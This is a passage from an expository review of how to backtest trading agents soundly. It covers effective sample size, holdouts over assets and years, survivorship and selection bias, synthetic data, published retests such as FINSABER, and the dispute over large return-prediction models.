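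In agent testing, r is the correlation between the agent's profits on different assets. If the agent only buys, market-wide movements affect its profit on every stock, and r may be close to 0.3. A market-neutral agent buys some stocks and sells others short so that these movements roughly cancel. Its r may be as low as 0.02, so testing it on 500 stocks provides far more evidence. *Quant 4.0* (2023) describes the same principle in fund management, where only independent decisions count towards a strategy's breadth.

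A researcher can estimate n without calculating every correlation, by comparing the variance of an equal-weighted portfolio with its variance if the assets were independent. *Correlation without Factors in Retail Cryptocurrency Markets* (2024) uses this approach. For example, if profits on each of 50 independent assets had a volatility of 20%, their average would have a volatility of 2.8%. If the average's actual volatility is 9%, then n = 50 × (2.8/9)², or about 5.

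### Why new assets need new years too

In the coin-flip market, an agent memorised which 125 days of a year one stock went up. It can also profit from a second stock that has a correlation of 0.3 with the first, if it can recognise the date from a market-wide input such as the level of an index. Holding the second stock on the same 125 days gains about 37 points on average before costs, with a Sharpe ratio of about 3.4. Although the agent never trained on the second stock, this profit comes entirely from the memorised dates and would not recur the next year.

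Holding out assets and periods together avoids this problem.

| Test data | Error the test can expose | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training assets, later years | Memorised dates | Favouring assets that happen to keep rising |
| New assets, training years | Fitting particular assets | Memorised market-wide movements |
| New assets, later years | Both of these | Failure in regimes absent from those years |

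Price series that are nearly identical should be kept together, either in the training set or in the test set. Alphabet, for instance, has two classes of listed shares whose prices move almost identically, so training on one and testing on the other adds practically no new evidence.

*Does a Trading Policy Need to Know What It Trades?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives a good example of a joint test. Its agents carry out orders rather than choose what to buy, and they decide whether to wait for a better price or pay the spread and trade immediately. Tran and Yu trained them on 954 stocks in 2019 and tested them without retraining on 1,964 other stocks in 2020–21 and 2,629 stocks in 2025–26, as well as on cryptocurrencies and a second exchange. They fixed the policies before ten of the test days on that exchange had taken place.

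On new stocks, the best policy's trading cost was within 0.015 spreads per share of that of a policy also trained on the stock being tested. That gap is about a fifth of what learning saved. Tran and Yu warn that a small gap is weak evidence of generalization, because one stock made up only about one part in 2,000 of the comparison policy's training data and could hardly have influenced it. Policies trained on a single stock did no better on that stock, which is stronger evidence. None of the agents coped with spreads outside the range they had trained on, a failure that a test on similar stocks would have missed.

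### FINSABER: from six months to two decades

FINSABER is a framework for testing trading strategies over long periods and many stocks. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used it to retest FinMem and FinAgent, two published agents built on language models. Each day, these agents decide whether to buy, sell or hold a single stock. Their original tests covered six months and five or six stocks.

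The researchers began with four of those stocks over the original dates, October 2022 to April 2023. FinMem's published Sharpe ratio on Tesla was 2.68, but their reruns gave 0.93 with one language model and 0.40 with another. Both still beat holding Tesla, which had a ratio of −0.34. On Microsoft, the reruns gave −0.55 and 0.79, compared with 0.97 for holding. The standard error over six months is about 1.4, so these results could not establish whether FinMem or holding was better.

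Li, Kim and colleagues also point out that FinMem's return on Microsoft went from +23% to −22% when the test ran two months longer. They attribute this to sensitivity to the test dates. However, the two figures come from different papers, and a drop that large would require a 37% loss in the two extra months. The largest fall from a peak in the longer test was 29%, so the two runs must have traded differently during the months they shared.

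Over two decades, the agents' advantage on these stocks mostly disappeared. On Tesla, FinMem's ratio was 0.64 and buy-and-hold's was 0.63. On Netflix, FinMem's was 0.29 and FinAgent's was −0.51, while buy-and-hold's was 0.62. A PPO agent trailed buy-and-hold on all four stocks, with ratios of 0.34 to 0.54 against 0.46 to 0.63. But these four companies are famous because they succeeded, which favours buy-and-hold.

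The main test therefore used selection rules that picked new stocks every year from the companies in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the market. Every strategy traded each chosen stock separately for a year. The table shows average results from 2004 to 2024 for two of the four selection rules. One picked five stocks at random each year and covered 91 companies in total. The other picked recent winners and covered 84. ARIMA is a conventional statistical forecasting method.

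| Strategy | Random stocks: Sharpe ratio | Random stocks: annual return | Recent winners: Sharpe ratio | Recent winners: annual return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| PPO | 0.18 | 3.3% | 0.19 | 1.9% |
| TD3 | 0.17 | 3.7% | 0.19 | 3.5% |
| SAC | 0.10 | 1.4% | 0.20 | 5.6% |
| A2C | 0.09 | 1.9% | 0.11 | 2.5% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
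| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Buy-and-hold had a higher Sharpe ratio than every reinforcement-learning and language-model agent in the table. It also had the highest ratio on low-volatility stocks, at 0.70, compared with 0.42 for A2C and 0.24 for FinAgent.

Most of the reinforcement-learning results are close to or below the paper's assumed risk-free rate of 3%. On random stocks, these agents' returns were at most about half as volatile as buy-and-hold's, which suggests that they often held cash. The agents trained on no more than two years of earlier prices and used fixed settings, so the test shows how standard agents do with very little data, and a carefully tuned agent might do better.

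In the paper, the language-model agents do significantly worse than buy-and-hold on random stocks, with p-values of 0.000003 for FinMem and 0.0008 for FinAgent. These p-values may be too small, because stocks in the same year share the same market. If the tests treat every stock in every year as independent, and the differences from buy-and-hold have a correlation of 0.3 within a year, then five stocks provide only as much information as 2.3 independent ones. The p-values would then rise to about 0.002 and 0.02. The evidence that FinMem underperforms would still be convincing, but FinAgent's underperformance would be less certain.

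FinAgent's 14% return on recent winners is the highest in the table. After allowing for its exposure to the market, Li, Kim and colleagues estimate an excess return of 6.6% a year with a p-value of 0.35, and conclude that neither agent has genuine skill. But that p-value implies a standard error of about 7 points, so the test can neither establish nor rule out a large advantage.

### Results in rising and falling markets

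Li, Kim and colleagues also sorted the results by market regime. They called a calendar year a bull market if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, a bear market if it fell by at least 20%, and sideways otherwise. The average Sharpe ratios were as follows:

| Strategy | Bull years | Bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

Both agents took too little risk when prices rose and lost more than buy-and-hold when prices fell. The paper's text says FinAgent halved the shortfall in bear markets, but that is inconsistent with these figures. No active strategy beat buy-and-hold in bull years. Among the reinforcement-learning agents, A2C captured some of the gains when prices rose and limited its losses, while PPO and SAC had more erratic results.

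The bear-market result is less general than it looks, because 2008 was the only calendar year in the twenty-year period when the index fell by 20% or more. Both 2022, when it fell by about 19%, and 2020, when stocks lost a third of their value within weeks but ended the year higher, count as sideways. Adding more stocks from 2008 would not add a second bear market.

Zhu and colleagues chose ten short test windows to cover different market regimes, and added one continuous window of 548 trading days. The short windows show which regimes an agent fails in, but its average result across them is not a forecast, because crises may be more common in the chosen windows than in real markets. The continuous window has a more natural mix of regimes.

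Repeating a run with different random seeds does not show how results vary between market periods. *Plan Before You Trade* (2026) retrained its agents for separate tests on 2023, 2024 and 2025, and notes that its margins of error reflect differences between seeds within a year, not between years.

### Companies that disappeared

Survivorship bias arises when a test includes only assets that lasted. Suppose ten stocks each fall from $100 to $20. Four recover to $40, and the other six become worthless when their companies go bankrupt. An agent that buys every stock at $20 ends up with an average of $16 a share, a loss of 20%. If the database contains only companies that still exist, the same agent appears to have doubled its money.

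Comparing the agent with buy-and-hold on the same stocks doesn't fully correct for survivorship bias, because the size of the bias depends on the strategy. The bias inflates the returns of a rule that buys after steep falls more than those of most rules, because the database includes only companies that survived their falls.

Testing on today's index members introduces a related bias. Tesla joined the S&P 500 in December 2020, after its share price had risen about eightfold that year. A backtest that starts in 2015 with today's members therefore includes Tesla before the rise that got it into the index. To avoid this, researchers need the membership list for each date and the prices of companies that left, including any final loss.

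Li, Kim and colleagues cite fund research estimating that survivorship bias adds 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year to returns. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, caution that such figures do not apply directly to stock backtests. They reviewed 18 studies of language-model trading, and the question of how the assets were chosen arose in 14. None of the 14 reconstructed past membership or explained what happened when a company left the market. Xia and colleagues found some form of survivorship control reported in 48 of 80 systems, so the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a control.

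### Choosing assets and dates afterwards

Testing across many periods and assets protects against luck only if the researcher can't choose which results to report. Suppose an agent with no skill trades 20 independent assets for a year, and its designer reports only the best five. Their Sharpe ratios will average about 1.2, and a portfolio split equally among the five will have a ratio of about 2.7. A reader sees success on five out of five assets. Moving the start date to just after a bad month inflates results in a similar way.

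The choice of assets can also use later information even if nobody looks at the agent's results. CryptoTrade, a language-model agent that Xu and colleagues reviewed, justified its choice of cryptocurrencies by their market values in June 2024, although its main tests used data from 2023. FinCon, another agent, required more than 800 news articles per stock across the training and test periods combined, so news from the test period helped decide which stocks qualified. Nobody has measured how much either choice affected returns.

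Some tests are less broad than they sound. *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) reports that its agent generalises across "heterogeneous assets", but these are Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Netflix and Tesla. If the agent's profits on each pair of these stocks had a correlation of 0.5, the five together would provide only as much evidence as about 1.7 independent assets. All five stocks were also already known to have done well.

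It is better to choose assets by a fixed rule. *Who Should Be on the Panel?* (2026), which reuses FINSABER's price data, added four stocks to a familiar set. Using only data from the training period, it found the stock with the most news in each sector not yet represented, then kept the four with the highest news counts. This rule favours large companies, but the test results could not influence the choice.

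### What to fix and what to report

Xu and colleagues propose that researchers write a dated protocol before the final test. Combined with the lessons from FINSABER and the experiments on trained agents, a sound version has these parts:

1. Fix the list of assets, the test dates, the main measure and the permitted tuning in advance. Take the assets from historical membership lists, and keep failed companies in the test until their last price.
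2. Reserve some assets and some years that play no part in training or selection, and test on the two together.
3. Compare the agent with buy-and-hold, equal weighting, a simple rule such as momentum, and random trades of similar frequency, all on the same assets.
4. Charge every strategy realistic fees and spreads, and report returns before and after these costs.
5. Publish the result for every period and every seed, including failed runs, and show the variation between periods separately from the variation between seeds.
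6. Record every configuration tried, so that readers can correct for selection.
7. Report the worst period and the worst asset beside the average.

Averages can hide severe losses. On randomly selected stocks in FINSABER, FinMem's largest fall from a peak averaged 24%, but on shares of the tractor maker Deere it approached 75% during the 2008 crisis. Some bad years are normal, so the worst result should be compared with the worst expected by chance. Over 20 independent years, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has an expected worst yearly ratio of about −0.9. A year at −3 would be a much stronger sign of a problem than a year at −0.9.

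Published work falls well short of this standard. Of the ten studies in Xu and colleagues' review that used real prices and gave full dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer. According to the review's text, only four of 14 studies reported separate results for at least two defined market periods, although the figure in its summary table is six. The reviewers chose the studies by hand, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

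### Strategies that are meant to be narrow

A designer may object that an agent specialised in natural gas futures need not succeed with bank shares, and that one built for crises may do nothing useful in calm years. Xu and colleagues accept narrow claims about a fixed set of assets, provided the researcher chose the set before the test period.

The timing of that choice matters because a failed general strategy is easy to relabel as a specialised one. If a worthless agent is tested in ten separate years, its best year has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.5, and its designer could then declare it a specialist in that kind of market. A designer who names the specialty and the reason for it before testing can still test broadly within it, for example on gas prices at several trading hubs or in crises from different decades.

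An agent that works only in certain regimes also has to recognise them as they happen. Some systems train a separate agent for each regime and switch between them, which makes the switching signal critical, as *Regime-Aware Portfolio Management via Retrieval-Augmented LLM-Guided Expert Switching* (2026) points out. Suppose one agent gains 20% in rising years and loses 20% in falling years, and a second does the opposite. If the researcher labels the years in hindsight, the pair appears to earn 20% every year. With a signal that is right 60% of the time, the pair earns an average of 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 20, or 4%, before costs. The backtest therefore has to include the signal's mistakes and each agent's results in every regime.

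## Can training methods make up for scarce data?

Training methods can only partly make up for scarce data. Training on more assets gives an agent new market data, but the new information grows more slowly than the number of assets. Artificial prices add variety, but researchers have to build them from the same short history. Limits on the policy reduce how much noise it can fit, but they don't add information.

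### Using each asset as a lesson

Velay and colleagues point out that each random group of stocks gives an agent a new environment. There are about 10³⁵ ways to draw 20 stocks from 500, so an agent can train without seeing the same group twice, and it gains little by memorising that one company did well. But all the groups share the same dates. If every pair of stocks has a correlation of 0.3, the equal-weighted portfolios of two groups with no shared stocks still have a correlation of about 0.9, so a crash looks much the same in every group. In Velay and colleagues' experiments, some agents kept the same weights whichever stocks they received.

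Another option is to apply the same small network to each asset separately. The network doesn't grow with the number of assets, and it has to fit all their histories with a single rule. Correlation between stocks makes extra ones less useful for training, just as it does for testing, but the effect is much smaller if the agent learns from each stock's return relative to the market. Sharing a network therefore helps most with choosing between assets and least with timing the whole market.

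### Noise and reshuffled history

The simplest way to vary a price history is to add random noise in every episode. Suppose a day's return in the coin-flip market was +1%, and the researcher adds noise with a standard deviation of 1%. Over 1,000 episodes, that day's return still averages 1%, give or take 0.03 percentage points, so an agent that recognises the day still learns to hold the stock. Noise helps only if it hides the date, but an agent can still recognise a sequence of 60 returns when each is slightly altered.

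Block resampling changes the order of events. Five years of data contain 63 blocks of 20 trading days, and drawing blocks at random gives a new history each time. The agent can no longer learn which block comes next, but it can recognise a block from its first few days and recall the rest. Shorter blocks leave less to recall but destroy more real patterns. For example, shuffling 20-day blocks destroys a tendency for the past year's winners to keep rising.

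### Generated prices

A generator produces new price histories that resemble the recorded one. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading* uses a very simple generator to train a forecasting model. The generator estimates each stock's average return and volatility, draws random returns that match them, and recalculates the model's 213 inputs from those returns. The benefit levelled off at about two artificial copies of the data. The paper suggests that the copies mainly made training smoother and added little new information about returns.

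This generator also reproduces the errors in its estimates. If a stock has an annual volatility of 20%, an estimate of its average yearly return from five years of data has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. If the true average is 8% but the estimate is 17%, a thousand generated histories will average about 17%, and the agent will learn to hold the stock with more confidence than the data justify.

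More elaborate generators use neural networks. Sun and Lyuu (2022), in *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting*, use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other:

1. For each day of a new price path, the program draws five random numbers.
2. The first network, the generator, turns these numbers into a price for each day. It has a memory, so each price can depend on earlier days.
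3. The second network, the discriminator, receives both real and generated paths. For each day, it estimates the probability that the path is real.
4. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two kinds apart, and adjusts the generator to make its paths harder to detect.
5. After training, fresh random numbers give a new path each time.

A generator can't supply a kind of crisis that is missing from its training data, because the discriminator would learn that no real path looks like that, and training would push the generator away from it (see step 4). If the history contains one crisis, the generator may copy it closely or leave it out. A researcher can add an invented crisis by hand, but has to guess its size, speed and frequency.

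Sun and Lyuu used the generated paths to judge fixed trading rules, not to train agents. Because they worked with simulated prices, they could compare the generated paths with paths from the true process. For each combination of price process and rule they tried, the rule received the same verdict on both kinds of path for 73 to 100 of 100 parameter settings. With real prices, the discriminator would have to be trained on a single history cut into pieces.

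Tests with agents are also limited. *Generating solution paths of Markovian stochastic differential equations using diffusion models* (2025) trained agents on 40 price paths and added generated ones. Adding one generated path per episode raised the Sharpe ratio by an average of 3.2%, and adding 40 raised it by 5.3%, or from 1.00 to about 1.05, for example. The 40 "real" paths were simulations of a market whose dynamics never change, so the agents started with 40 independent histories, while a real trader has only one.

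*Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) proposes alternating between real and synthetic prices. The agent trains for ten episodes on real prices, ten on synthetic prices, ten on a newly generated set, and so on, so that it doesn't replay one price path throughout. *History Is Not Enough* (2026) trains DQN and PPO agents using a system that learned how to alter price data for a forecasting model. It reports that the DQN agent became more prudent, for example by selling before a fall. A few well-timed sales are weak evidence, because an agent that simply trades less will sometimes appear to have foreseen a fall.

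### Simulated markets with other traders

Generated prices, like recorded ones, don't react to the agent's orders, but prices in a simulator that includes other traders can. Suppose the last trade was at $100.00, and other traders offer 100 shares at $100.02, 200 at $100.03 and 500 at $100.05. An agent that buys 500 shares pays an average of about $100.04 and uses up the cheapest offers. The programmed traders may then raise their prices or withdraw. In a simple replay of recorded prices, the agent would have bought all 500 shares at $100.00 without affecting later prices.

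*OpenFinGym* cites ABIDES-Gym as a simulator at this level of detail. The paper's own tasks for generated markets compare artificial and real series on the distribution of returns, their correlation over time, volatility and extreme losses. These checks can reveal an unrealistic market, but they can't confirm that the simulated traders react correctly, because recorded prices don't show how the market would have responded to an order that was never sent. An agent may learn to exploit behavior found only in the programmed traders. Such simulators are therefore more useful for learning how to carry out large orders than for learning which stocks will rise.

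### Offline methods

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed record of past actions and their results. The main danger is that the agent overestimates the value of actions that are rare in the record and can't correct the error by trying them. Offline methods therefore lower the estimated value of these actions or penalise the policy for moving away from the recorded behaviour.

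This matters less in market replay, because the simulator can calculate the result of every small trade. In the one-step example at the start, it can calculate the reward for holding or selling as easily as for the purchase the agent made. The agent has complete information about its possible actions that day, but only one version of the day's prices, and staying close to recorded actions doesn't provide another.

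Offline methods matter more for large orders and market making, where the records show only what happened to orders traders actually sent. Keeping an agent close to a sensible strategy such as equal weighting may also help in ordinary replay, but there it would help by limiting how much noise the agent can fit.

### Limiting what the policy can fit

The benefit of a smaller policy is easiest to calculate for a rule whose position is a weighted sum of k unrelated signals. If all the signals are worthless, each one's in-sample Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√y after y years. The squared ratio of the best combination is the sum of the squared individual ratios, so its in-sample ratio is about √(k/y). With five years of data, fitting five weights produces a Sharpe ratio of about 1 from noise alone, and fitting 50 produces about 3.2. A neural network with 10,000 weights can fit far more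 noise unless it is constrained.

Several methods can limit overfitting without making the network smaller. Dropout switches off random units during training, so that the network can't rely on just a few of them to memorise a trade. Weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero. Early stopping, which helped the Taiwanese agents, ends training when validation results stop improving.

A penalty on turnover is less reliable at preventing memorisation. In the coin-flip market, buying and selling costs 0.6% in fees and one memorised up day earns 1%, so the trade is still profitable in training. With a penalty of 1% per trade, only rises of more than 2% would be worth trading, but the penalty would also stop an agent from using most real signals, which are much weaker.

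Averaging the positions of agents trained with different random seeds reduces the effect of chance in training, but it doesn't correct mistakes the agents share. It also saves trading fees when one agent would buy what another would sell.

### AlphaZeroBeta

*AlphaZeroBeta*, a July 2026 paper by Boris Belyakov, combines several of these remedies. Its agent is market-neutral and uses a version of PPO with a memory. Belyakov chose not to use synthetic data and relied instead on large numbers of stocks, dropout, weight decay and early stopping.

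Each agent trained on three years of data. Belyakov used the next six months to decide when to stop training and to check the settings, and tested the agent on the six months after that. He repeated this 22 times, covering 2014 to 2024, for each combination of nine seeds and seven stock indices, which made 1,386 agents in total. All his reported results come from the test periods. The table gives Sharpe ratios after costs. The last column shows the best of three alternatives: holding the index, a portfolio designed to maximise the Sharpe ratio, and one designed to have no correlation with the index.

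| Index | AlphaZeroBeta | Same agent without a penalty for correlation with the index | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Composite | 1.63 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| S&P 500 | 1.61 | 1.12 | 0.91 |
| Nasdaq-100 | 1.48 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Dow Jones | 1.20 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Hang Seng | 1.04 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| FTSE 100 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| DAX | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

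At face value, this is strong evidence, because the standard error over 11 years is about 0.3 and even the DAX result is nearly three standard errors above zero. Part of the profit came from momentum, since the agent's returns moved with those of a momentum strategy in all six markets Belyakov checked. After adjusting for momentum and other known patterns, he still found excess returns of 7% to 14% a year, 2.1 to 3.4 standard errors above zero. He did not include a momentum strategy among the alternatives.

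Several details make the figures hard to rely on:

- **Timing.** The text describes trades at about the next day's close. The published code, however, credits the agent with the return that starts from the closing price it has just observed, so it trades at a price it could not have known in time.
- **Spread between tests.** Belyakov gives standard deviations of 0.19 to 0.48 across the half-year tests and seeds. Chance alone should make half-year Sharpe ratios vary by about 1.4, so these figures can't be what he describes.
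- **Costs.** The agent traded an average of 56% of the account's value per day. At the assumed 0.3% fee for Shanghai stocks, that would cost 0.17% a day, or more than 40% a year, yet the paper puts costs at 0.08% to 0.12% a day in the most active periods.
- **Losses.** The paper gives 67% as the largest fall from holding the S&P 500. The index's worst fall in those years was about 34%.
- **Choice of stocks.** The Shanghai test uses a list of companies from February 2025, which introduces survivorship bias. Without Shanghai, the average ratio is still 1.19.

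The turnover penalty also can't have restrained the agent much. The reward divides each day's return by the portfolio's volatility. If that volatility is 0.5% a day, a trading cost of 0.056% lowers the reward by 0.11, while the turnover penalty for the same trades lowers it by only 0.00056. Belyakov set the penalties by hand in pilot experiments and does not say which years the experiments covered.

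The study does not show whether its remedies for scarce data worked, because Belyakov did not train versions with fewer stocks, without dropout or with synthetic data. He describes each stock as a separate learning signal, but the network's last layer has a separate set of 512 weights for each stock. For Shanghai's 2,200 stocks, that is about 1.1 million weights to learn from 756 days. A network that applied the same rule to every stock would make better use of the data.

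### The dispute over model size

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* is a prominent challenge to the advice to keep models small. In it, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024) argue that very large models can forecast returns better than small ones, even when they have many more parameters than observations. They forecast the US stock market's monthly return from 15 variables, such as interest rates and the previous month's return. They turned these into as many as 12,000 random features, which are sines and cosines of randomly weighted sums of the variables. They then fitted a linear regression on the features to as few as 12 months of data, and used its forecast to set how much to invest.

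A 2022 working paper reports that its trading strategy achieved a Sharpe ratio up to about 0.47 higher than holding the market between 1926 and 2020, with a t-statistic near 3. The strategy also reduced its investment before 14 of 15 recessions.

With 12,000 coefficients and 12 observations, countless solutions fit the data perfectly. The method picks the one with the smallest coefficients. A further ridge penalty, which charges the model for large coefficients, can shrink them more. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, explain why the perfect fit does so little harm. If the features are worthless, then under simplifying assumptions the extra forecasting error is

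σ² / (P/T − 1)

where σ² is the variance of returns, P the number of features and T the number of observations, with P larger than T. With 12 months of data, 13 features give an extra error of 12σ², 24 features give σ², and 12,000 give about 0.001σ². The largest model does little damage because its forecast stays close to the average return of the past 12 months.

Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that the large model's forecast is a weighted average of the 12 returns in its training data. Each month's weight depends on how similar its variables were to today's, roughly according to

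exp(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two sets of variables. A distance of 0.5 gives 0.61, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14. Most of the variables change slowly, so recent months are the most similar and get the most weight, which makes the strategy a form of momentum. When the variables become volatile, all the distances grow and the strategy invests less. That would explain why it retreated before recessions without having learned to predict them.

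Nagel tested this by adding artificial reversals to the returns, so that losses tended to follow gains. A model that learned from its data should have switched to betting on reversals, but the strategy kept following momentum and underperformed the market. In another test, he removed most of the variables' power to predict returns but kept their persistence and changes in volatility, and the strategy performed nearly as well as before.

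Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after adding an intercept, which Kelly and colleagues had left out of the model. The table gives their Sharpe ratios.

| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| Investing according to the past 12 months' average return | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Model with 12,000 features, no ridge penalty | 0.56 | 0.34 |

The large model did well when the simple average did, and both fell behind the market at the same times. Guo and colleagues also gave the model variables from randomly chosen other periods. Over the whole sample, the model's Sharpe ratio with the real variables was higher than only a third of its Sharpe ratios with the mismatched ones.

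In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply that such criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the original theory or findings. They distinguish a model's nominal size from its effective size, which shrinkage reduces. Guo and colleagues measure effective size by how strongly the fitted values respond to the data. With 12 observations, it can't exceed 12, however many features the model has. When they chose the ridge penalty by validation, the median effective size was about 2.5.

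Other work identifies conditions for large models to succeed. *High-Dimensional Learning in Finance* (Fallahgoul, 2025) derives minimum sample sizes for reliable learning, and Nagel notes that 12 months falls short of them. *Is sophistication a panacea?* (Laguerre, 2026) proves that a large random-feature model can't beat a forecast of zero if the penalty is too small. A weaker signal requires a larger penalty, and the signal must be stronger if the relationship between variables and returns changes after training. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) takes the middle position that complexity can coexist with sparsity, which means using only a few of the available features.

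The critics have the stronger argument about the 12-month model, because Nagel's reversal test shows directly that the model did not learn the momentum rule from its data. But their evidence doesn't refute the more general claim that a large model with enough shrinkage can outperform a small one when the data contain a real signal.

For trading agents, the dispute implies that the number of weights is a poor measure of overfitting risk. Kelly and colleagues note that early stopping has much the same effect on a neural network as a ridge penalty, so a large network may fit little noise after brief training but a great deal after thousands of episodes. It doesn't follow, though, that a large agent can learn a complex strategy from a short history. The theory covers regressions with fixed random features, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent adjusts its features as it trains, and nothing guarantees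 that it reaches the solution with the smallest weights.

Nagel's reversal test would work for agents too. A researcher could add reversals to the training prices, retrain the agent and see whether it still buys recent winners. *AlphaZeroBeta* would be a good candidate, since its returns followed momentum in every market Belyakov checked.

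## What can a good backtest establish about future returns?

A backtest shows what an agent would have earned in the past, provided that the test's assumptions about the data, the costs and how the market would have filled the orders hold. The result supports a forecast only if the profit had a cause other than luck, that cause persists, and the agent can collect the profit with real orders while other traders compete for it.

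An agent might buy shares when a company leaves a stock index and index funds have to sell. A careful backtest might show that this strategy earned 8% a year after costs. Next year's profit depends on whether the funds still sell in the same way and how many other traders are waiting to buy, and a backtest on past prices can't show either.

### What a pass is worth

The past profit may also be luck, which is more likely the rarer skill is among the agents tested. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 agents have skill, and that a test passes 80% of those and 5% of the rest. Then 40 skilled agents and about 48 unskilled ones pass, so an agent that passes has a 46% chance of being skilled. This test is demanding by the standards of the field, because it requires about six years of data if skill means a true Sharpe ratio of 1.

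A pass is much weaker evidence of skill when the designer has hidden other trials. A designer who tries seven independent, worthless versions of an agent and submits only the best has a 30% chance of passing (1 − 0.95⁷). At that rate, 285 unskilled agents pass along with the 40 skilled ones, so an agent that passes has only a 12% chance of being skilled. Extra versions would help skilled agents pass too, but even if all 50 did, the chance would be only 15%.

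Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general case:

odds after a pass = odds before × (pass rate with skill / pass rate without skill)

In the clean test, the odds of skill start at 1 to 19, and passing multiplies them by 80/5, or 16. Hidden trials reduce the multiplier to 80/30, or about 2.7.

| Share of agents with skill | Chance of skill after a pass, 5% false passes | Chance of skill after a pass, 30% false passes |
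|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 3% |
| 5% | 46% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 40% |

Nobody knows what share of agents are skilled, so a backtest alone can't give the probability that a particular agent is skilled. Two people can accept the same result and still reasonably disagree about whether to invest.

### Why a sound failure says more

An agent that fails the clean test has a 1.1% chance of being skilled, and hidden trials raise that chance only to 1.5%. The same trials lower the chance that a passing agent is skilled from 46% to 12%.

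Errors in a backtest, such as leakage, survivorship bias and missing costs, usually make an agent look better than it is, so an agent that loses money despite them is a poor candidate.

But failing a backtest is convincing evidence against an agent only if the test had enough data. With one year of prices, a test that passes 5% of unskilled agents passes only about 26% of those with a true Sharpe ratio of 1. If an agent had a 5% chance of being skilled before the test, failing lowers that chance only to 3.9%. The test year can also be unusual and give a misleading result, as the practice window did in Bencsik and colleagues' experiments.

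### A reason given in advance

A good reason to expect a profit can raise the odds, before the test begins, that an agent has skill. It also leaves the designer fewer versions to try and gives the agent more ways to fail the test. The index agent, for instance, should earn its profit in the days around a stock's removal from the index, and earn more in stocks that index funds own heavily. A rule that succeeded by luck is unlikely to show both patterns.

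In *… and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2016) catalogued 316 factors, characteristics such as a company's size that seem to explain why some stocks earn more than others. They argue that a new factor should have a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 3.0, instead of the usual 2.0, because researchers have tried so many. They would accept a lower threshold for a factor derived from theory, which leaves less room for data mining, but they still consider 2.0 too low.

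Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested whether predictors with a reason behind them have held up better than those without one. They generated about 29,000 ratios from company accounts without using any theory. For each of about 200 published predictors, they selected the ratios with t-statistics above 2.0 in that predictor's original sample period. After those periods ended, the published predictors kept 53% of their original return and these mined ratios kept 51%. Predictors that the original papers explained as a reward for risk did no better than the mined ratios, and if anything did worse.

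This is strong evidence that an explanation in a published paper adds little. It is weaker evidence against reasons given in advance, because a researcher can find a pattern first and explain it afterwards, and such an explanation does nothing to limit the search. A designer who wants credit for a reason should record it, with its predictions, before running the backtest.

### How backtests fared later

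Three large studies have compared backtests with what happened next.

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) examined 888 trading algorithms that members of the public wrote and backtested on the website Quantopian, each with at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, a correlation below 0.16. Volatility and the largest fall from a peak were better predictors.

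Noise alone would produce a similarly low figure, so that figure does not prove overfitting. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, two-year backtests with no overfitting would explain only about 4% of the variation in six-month results. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose writers had run more backtests, which is a more direct sign of overfitting.

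One example of selection is the algorithm that won Quantopian's first contest, which Wiecki and colleagues mention. Its writer explained on the site's forum that the stocks came from web searches for the best performers of the backtest period. The algorithm did very well in the contest's one-month test on new prices, but then performed badly. In the same discussion, Jessica Stauth, who co-wrote the study with Wiecki, defended backtests as a way to rule out plainly unprofitable ideas and find faults in an algorithm.

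Professional strategies have also performed worse live than in backtests. Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018) summarises a 2017 study by Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez of 215 strategies promoted by 17 investment banks. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years. The median strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 73% once live. Only 18 strategies matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative live ratios. The percentage fall was over 30 points greater for the most complex strategies than for the simplest, which is consistent with complexity giving designers more ways to fit noise.

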